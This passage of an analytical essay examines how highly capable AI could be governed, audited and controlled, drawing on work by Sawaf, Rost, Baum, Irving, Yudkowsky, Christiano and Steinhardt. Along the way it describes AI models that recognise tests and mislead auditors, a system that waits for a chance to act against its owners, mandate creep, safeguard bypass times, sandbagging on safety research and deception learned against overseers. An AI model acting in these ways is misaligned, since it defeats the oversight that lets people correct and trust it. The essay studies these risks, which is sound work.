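Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find further weaknesses in how the EU enforces the Act. National authorities share responsibility with the EU's AI Office, so an agent built on one company's model and sold by another can go unsupervised. Governments also struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a product whose risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale, whereas an agent adapts as it works. An assessor who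 approved an agent would therefore know little about its behavior a few months later.

Each of these chains ends at a public authority that answers to elected politicians or the courts. This is a reasonable place to stop if voters and judges can learn when the authority has failed. The dispute over the PCAOB shows how hard that can be even in accounting. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends measures that would help outsiders judge AI assessors, including public registers, regular tests of competence, protected channels for complaints and published disciplinary decisions.

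### Does governance fail when it needs the developer's cooperation?

All of these arrangements depend on the developer to let someone in or hand something over. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, considers this a fatal flaw. In Sawaf's view, a company that judges its own AI isn't governing it, just as a football team that officiates at its own match isn't being refereed. Outside regulation has the same defect if it relies entirely on the company's reports about the AI. The more severe the threat, the less anyone can rely on the company's cooperation, and if an AI acts on its own, the company may not control it at all.

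Sawaf concludes that whoever judges the system must be structurally separate from it. He proposes a layer between the AI and its users that would receive every request and every output before it took effect. The layer would apply public rules, be accountable to a body other than the developer, and keep its decisions open to inspection. It would also have to work as fast as the AI, which courts and auditors have never had to do.

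Part of this argument is convincing. If an evaluator is built into the system it evaluates, anything that corrupts the system may corrupt the evaluator too. A company can also have a commercial reason to overrule its own safety staff. But Sawaf treats voluntary cooperation and legally required cooperation as the same thing. The paper's main evidence is that no AI company paused after a 2023 open letter asked them all to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That shows how little a request can achieve, but it isn't evidence about a legal duty with penalties.

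Gujarat is a better test. Auditors there could take measurements only if the plant let them in, and plants knew the dates of visits in advance. The reform still worked, because the state could close a plant that submitted no audit. Oversight can work even when it depends on the governed party's cooperation, if refusing brings a heavy penalty and somebody can detect a false answer.

In Sawaf's precedents, too, the checking is less separate from the companies being checked than the paper suggests. Companies pay their financial auditors, and drug companies run most of the trials that regulators use to judge their drugs. These systems work, as far as they do, by combining the company's knowledge with an outside power to inspect and refuse approval.

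The argument is strongest where the developer doesn't know what its system is doing. No penalty can make the developer report what it doesn't know, so a law that relied entirely on its reports would fail even if everyone in the company were honest. But an outside layer might not have the information either, because it too would have to use either a model that might share the central system's blind spots or a weaker one that might not understand that system's plans.

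The proposed layer would also miss some dangerous activity, because an AI that helps train its successor inside the company may never interact with a customer. The developer would have to route that work through the layer, which again requires either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Sawaf leaves testing the design to later research. Separation looks valuable as protection against conflicts of interest, but there is no evidence yet that it can make up for a large capability gap.

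### What human auditors could measure

The auditors in Gujarat could do the work, but they failed because they had no reason to be honest. Both they and the engineers who checked them used standard equipment, and half of the repeat visits took place within ten days of the audit, so if the two readings for a pollutant repeatedly differed widely, somebody was probably cheating. Olken could find out how much gravel a road contained by digging it up. Changing the incentives worked because there was a right answer that a second person could find.

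No instrument measures whether a superintelligent system is honest. Suppose an auditor finds ten faults in such a system, and a second team repeats the work and finds the same ten. Under a bonus formula like Gujarat's, the auditor would earn the top rate even if the system had another 90 faults that neither team could recognise. The auditor is paid for agreeing with the second team, which is the same as being accurate only if the second team is right.

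An AI model can also respond to an audit in ways that a factory can't. An unannounced visit will expose a plant manager who switches on the filters only when expecting an inspector. Surprise is less effective with AI models that can recognise a test, and each new model may be better than the last at misleading its auditors.

Some questions about AI still have answers that a second team can confirm. At the February panel, Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that the UK AI Security Institute had needed only minutes to get around the safeguards of leading models in early 2025, and seven to ten hours for the latest ones. Another team could repeat the exercise and compare times. But Clare also said that most existing tests are narrow and soon out of date. Partnership on AI recommends testing auditors' competence, and those tests also need questions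 with known answers, as the experiments with AI judges did.

Auditors can check more about the developer and the governance layer than about the central system. They could check that monitors cover all the traffic they should, that the logs are complete, that reviewers don't report to the people whose work they review, and that someone has the authority to shut the system down. An auditor who understood nothing about a model's reasoning could have discovered that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors. Such an auditor could also confirm that every switching plan on the electricity grid had gone through the required reviews, but couldn't tell whether a plan that passed them was safe.

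## Political theory and expert disagreement about large capability gaps

Theories of government take for granted what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Political theorists rarely state this assumption, because everyone who has ever governed has been human. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, and legislators with economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target. Auditors lack this comparability when they can confirm that a plan passed every review but can't tell whether the plan is safe.

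### Six conditions for authority

Rost asks what happens to six familiar conditions for holding authority when that assumption fails. The test case is a superintelligence with limited power over people, which handles one task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, while governments keep their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, so the remaining problems don't come from bad intentions.

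| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict under a very large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The system is open to inspection, gives answers and faces sanctions | Failure that better technology might remove |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that better technology might remove |
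| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can make them well | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | A breakdown stays contained | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist in every version of the arrangement. Subsidiarity fails because a superintelligence might make nearly any decision better than a local council could. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first one well. It might also expand its mandate by exceeding it in a crisis and winning approval afterwards, or by pointing out that its task overlaps with others. Resilience fails because so much depends on one system. Rost regards both failures as hard problems of a familiar kind rather than structural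 ones, because independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate and several AI systems could check one another.

Legitimacy is harder. Rost follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power must be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A system's reasons may be hidden because people lack the tools to read them, which better tools could fix. But people may also be unable to follow the reasons even with full access, and Rost knows of no theory of what a public justification would look like in that case. If interpretability research showed that people could follow a superintelligent system's decisions, Rost would reclassify the legitimacy failure as one that technology might remove.

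Rost's most original claim is that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank, for example, can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. But legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require people to evaluate the system independently, so a very large capability gap would weaken all three at once. A court, a parliament and a regulator would then miss the same problems, as three AI governors with a shared blind spot would. Corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience fail for separate reasons.

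The claim is convincing for institutions that have to understand what they are judging, but weaker for checks that work without that understanding. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof without understanding its purpose, and the debate theorems describe judges who can test a conclusion while following only a small part of the argument.

Rost also considers the objection that the result follows from the definitions, and replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed so that everything fails them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system defined as one people can't understand must fail any test that requires them to understand it. The analysis is therefore more useful for how it sorts the failures than for its overall verdict.

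### When people govern the superintelligence

Rost's superintelligence holds authority over people, whereas the central system in the grid example can only propose actions. Rost's conclusions about accountability still apply almost unchanged, because a forum that can't evaluate a system's answer has the same problem whether the system rules or only makes proposals. Rost says that accountability checks can fail together for any governed system if the capability gap grows faster than the tools for understanding the system improve.

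Human governments have also faced the problem of corrigibility. Ancient Rome gave dictators full power in emergencies, for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him regret refusing. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone's good opinion, so people would have to rely on its willingness to accept correction or on barriers it couldn't get around. Nobody has demonstrated such barriers at that level of capability.

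A large capability gap affects legitimacy most. A parliament can explain in ordinary language why it lets an AI help run the grid, what limits apply and who can stop it. Citizens can judge that explanation without following the system's reasoning about any particular power line. This works only while the human decisions are real. If operators approve whatever the system proposes, they are formally responsible for decisions that nobody understands, and the system is in effect governing.

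Rost's worry about expanding mandates also applies here. People in a region whose AI runs the power grid well will be tempted to give it the water supply, then the railways. Each step may be sensible, but together they could leave people unable to take back control of any of these systems.

### Six arrangements already in use

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of the six conditions: sentencing software in American courts, the regulation of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspection (as an analogy), the UK AI Security Institute, and AI companies' voluntary commitments.

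The study found that what keeps overseers from seeing into a system changes as systems become more capable. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, predicts little better than untrained volunteers. Defendants can't examine it because its maker treats it as a trade secret, and a law requiring disclosure would largely solve that. Disclosure helps much less with a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. It also helps less when AI is part of the process meant to check AI, as it is by design in a governance layer made of AI agents. Rost calls this problem self-referential opacity.

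Legitimacy and non-domination were also strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost offers both patterns as hypotheses, because one person devised the framework and gave all the ratings, and the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions.

Two of the cases suggest that institutions matter a great deal. The FDA oversees somewhat more capable systems than the courts do, yet it has strong accountability and adequate legitimacy, while both are strained in sentencing. The nuclear case involves no AI capability, so it can't support a trend that depends on capability.

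The FDA could provide a better test. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. If it begins to authorise those, the same institution will face systems that are harder to evaluate. If its accountability remains strong, the institution's quality would look more important than the capability gap. If its accountability declines while its powers and budget stay the same, that would support Rost's view.

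### Older arguments about rule by the wise

Plato wanted wise guardians to rule. Rost draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that such guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. A superintelligence might have the knowledge but still lack the virtue, and its greater knowledge could make that lack easier to hide.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command, just as a doctor who is right about an operation can't force a patient to have it. This objection would apply even to a wise and benevolent system. It supports making a governed superintelligence an adviser, and it means that a record of excellent advice wouldn't by itself justify giving the system authority.

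Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, if people had an off switch for a superintelligence but couldn't use it in practice, the system would dominate them even if it had never harmed anyone.

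Pettit's idea also implies that successful control can be dangerous. A company with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could have uncontrolled power over everybody else. Better control over the system would then increase domination, unless the public also controlled the company.

Rost says Pettit's theory wasn't designed for a permanent capability gap, and suggests that barriers strong enough to stop arbitrary interference might provide some of the protection people now get by contesting decisions. An enforcement layer that withstood long and determined attacks by a much more capable system would make this more plausible. People would still need a way to contest the rules the layer enforced.

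### Can a good record replace reasons?

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offers the most promising basis for trusting a system whose reasons people can't follow. In his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient who wants to recover may do better by following a doctor's instructions than by working out a treatment alone. The patient can do this without understanding the medicine, but needs some way to tell whether the doctor's patients get better.

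Rost sees two ways this could fail with a superintelligence. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also influence the measures people use to judge it, and it may be the only one able to tell whether those measures still capture what people care about.

A record also can't reveal misbehaviour that depends on an opportunity that hasn't come up yet. Suppose a grid company thinks there is a 60% chance that its central system is reliable, a 30% chance that it is careless and causes a serious failure in one plan out of 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is waiting for a rare opportunity to act against its owners. The system then carries out 10,000 plans without a serious failure.

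| What the system is like | Chance before | Chance of a perfect record | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 100% | 86% |
| Careless | 30% | 0.005% | under 0.01% |
| Waiting | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The company is right to trust the system more with ordinary work. But it should also think it slightly more likely than before that the system is waiting, because the record has ruled out carelessness but can't show whether the system is trustworthy or waiting.

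So a track record can be enough for frequent tasks if people measure the results with their own instruments and can undo bad ones, but not for a first irreversible decision. The company could learn more by staging such a decision so convincingly that a system waiting for the opportunity would take it, but experts disagree about how much such tests reveal.

### Setting limits in advance

People may not need to judge every act if they can decide beforehand what the system may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would remove most of the secretary's benefit, while reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect, for example, the confidentiality of particular correspondents.

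Under one proposal, the person overseeing an AI agent writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out rules, constraints and values, and says when the agent must stop and refer the matter to her. Afterwards, she reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda. A human secretary would learn much of this through training and conversation, but an AI agent can't be relied on to do so. The agenda also has to state broader purposes, because a self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

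Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for the results, even if they were not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. This gives a clear answer to Bovens's problem of many hands, but people may not be able to take adequate precautions against a system much more capable than they are.

For the electricity grid, the most useful limits would be on results that people can check without understanding the AI's plans. A public authority could require that human crews always be able to run the grid for three days without the central system, and test this twice a year by disconnecting the system. If a year of apparently harmless switching operations had made the region dependent on the AI, the next test would probably show it. Citizens could also assess the reasons for the limit and argue about whether three days was long enough.

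Limits set in advance still require judgement. Baum and colleagues list four ways the method can fail: people specify the wrong agenda, the system receives a distorted version of it, the system doesn't comply, or the later inspection misses what happened. A large capability gap could make all four worse. People can't forbid effects they haven't imagined, and they may not recognise those effects in the logs.

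Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving increasingly capable agents the same agenda for a long task, then having a separate team spend months looking for cumulative harm that the agenda and the inspections missed. If the missed harm stayed level as the agents improved, Rost's conclusions would look too pessimistic. If it grew quickly, limits set in advance would offer much less protection against a superintelligence than they do against an AI secretary.

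### Where Yudkowsky and Irving part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped identify the Löbian obstacle, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the first paper on AI debate, argued about these problems for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. They began by stating beliefs and showing with the height of a hand how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that superalignment, the task of aligning a superintelligence, was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026), and Irving signalled high disagreement.

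Irving disagrees, but he isn't confident in current methods. In an interview recorded that June, he told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove, even in a simplified mathematical model, that the oversight methods now in use would work for a superintelligence. He expects a sharp change once models surpass the people supervising them. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Today's models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them don't show what a long debate between superintelligent systems would be like.

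One real difference between the two is how accurately they think developers have to aim. Irving hopes that a model which starts out close enough to good behaviour will help its trainers correct the remaining errors, so that each generation improves on the last. He accepts that if training has to hit a precise target, "we're not going to make it". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and predicts human extinction if developers build one with anything like present methods.

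They also differ on how much AI can help. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI able to solve the problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to rely heavily on AI for theoretical work, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. That is a good answer for the mathematics, but someone still has to judge whether the mathematical model resembles real training, which a proof checker cannot do.

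Irving thinks an equally capable opponent could provide a check. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson watched senators leave the chamber and called votes when the balance favoured him. Robert Moses, a New York official, drafted bills with hidden clauses that gave him power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving suggests that an opponent as capable as Johnson or Moses would have exposed these tricks.

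These examples support debate when an ordinary legislator can see the trick once somebody points it out, but not when the judge can't follow the explanation. A second Moses might also have preferred to share the power, which brings back the problem of collusion.

Researchers could test Irving's hopes on a small scale with Go. They could train a Go program using only a weak player's verdicts on its moves, with a second program criticising each move, and then play it against strong opponents. If the program kept improving long after it had surpassed its judge, that would be evidence for Irving's view. If it learned bad habits that neither the judge nor the critic noticed, that would support Yudkowsky's doubts. Success in Go would not show whether the method works on a system that is trying to deceive its judge.

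The two men's views have similar implications for the pace of AI development. Irving wants it to slow down now, and Bensinger and colleagues call for an aggressive policy response. Reed, who interviewed Irving, gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on which of them is right. Developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and can try again, but they may not recover from a serious alignment failure. Reed adds that proof of a fundamental obstacle could itself justify slowing down.

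### Christiano's estimate of the time left

Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

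Together, these numbers imply a high risk of takeover once superintelligence exists. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence within the year, a takeover risk above 10% would mean that more than 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrived led to a takeover that year. The estimates are Christiano's judgement, not the output of a model.

Christiano also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against his doubt, although that model's deception was visible in tests. Weak security makes the problem worse, because if somebody stole a dangerous system that a company had held back, a copy could run outside the governance layer. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research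 secrets.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Irving's answer to similar uncertainty is to pursue several approaches at once and hope that a few succeed. As with using several AI governors, this helps less if the approaches share a weakness, such as requiring people to recognise a good result.

Christiano's one-year forecast will soon be testable, but a year without superintelligence would be weak evidence against his views, because he gave a two-in-three chance that it would not arrive in that time. Better evidence that he is too pessimistic about governance would be companies repeatedly detecting serious problems in their most capable internal models, stopping in time, and keeping those models secure while they worked on a solution.

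### AI trained specifically for oversight

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce, thinks developers can build tools that detect such problems without first building a superintelligent governor. A governor could be a specialised assistant that is better than any person at a few oversight tasks, such as searching records for misconduct or finding the inputs that make a model misbehave. It doesn't have to be better than the central system at everything.

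Steinhardt's argument relies on harmful behaviour being easier to confirm than to find. For example, a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malicious software may be hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm, so confirmed finds can serve as rewards for training the AI that searches for them. In one project, researchers trained AI to look for harmful behaviour in other models, using a language model as the judge. The trained AI found responses that encouraged self-harm or reinforced delusions.

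The same approach works for some questions about a model's internal activity. An assistant describes what makes an artificial neuron respond. Researchers use the description to predict when the neuron will respond to new text, and can then compare the predictions with its actual activity. A small model trained for this task described neurons better than GPT-4, a general model that was probably about ten times larger.

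This result matters because Engels and colleagues linked success at oversight to general capability. If specialised training can improve oversight without raising general capability, a large capability gap may be less dangerous than their figures suggest. Outside auditors could also build good assistants without owning a leading model, which would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

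But Steinhardt's method works best for faults that are easy to confirm. A reader of the proposal asked about cheating that fools expert programmers, or a model that quietly does poor work on safety research. Steinhardt hopes an assistant could break such behaviour into simpler parts that people can verify. Debate relies on a similar hope, and both would fail if the important fault appeared only when the parts were combined.

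The same reader warned that a model trained against an overseer could learn to deceive it, even if the overseer was superhuman at grading. Using the assistants only for audits would give the model less opportunity to learn their weaknesses, but it would give up their help in training. Steinhardt suggests that small, specialised assistants are at least less likely than the largest models to develop unexpected tendencies.

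Steinhardt proposes judging an assistant by whether people can answer probing questions about a model after using the assistant to examine it. Researchers could repeat that test with one assistant and increasingly capable models, each with hidden faults that only the researchers know. If people's answers stayed accurate as the models improved, a specialised governor might cope with a widening capability gap. If accuracy fell with each new model, developers would have to keep making the assistants more capable too, and would again need a way to check them.
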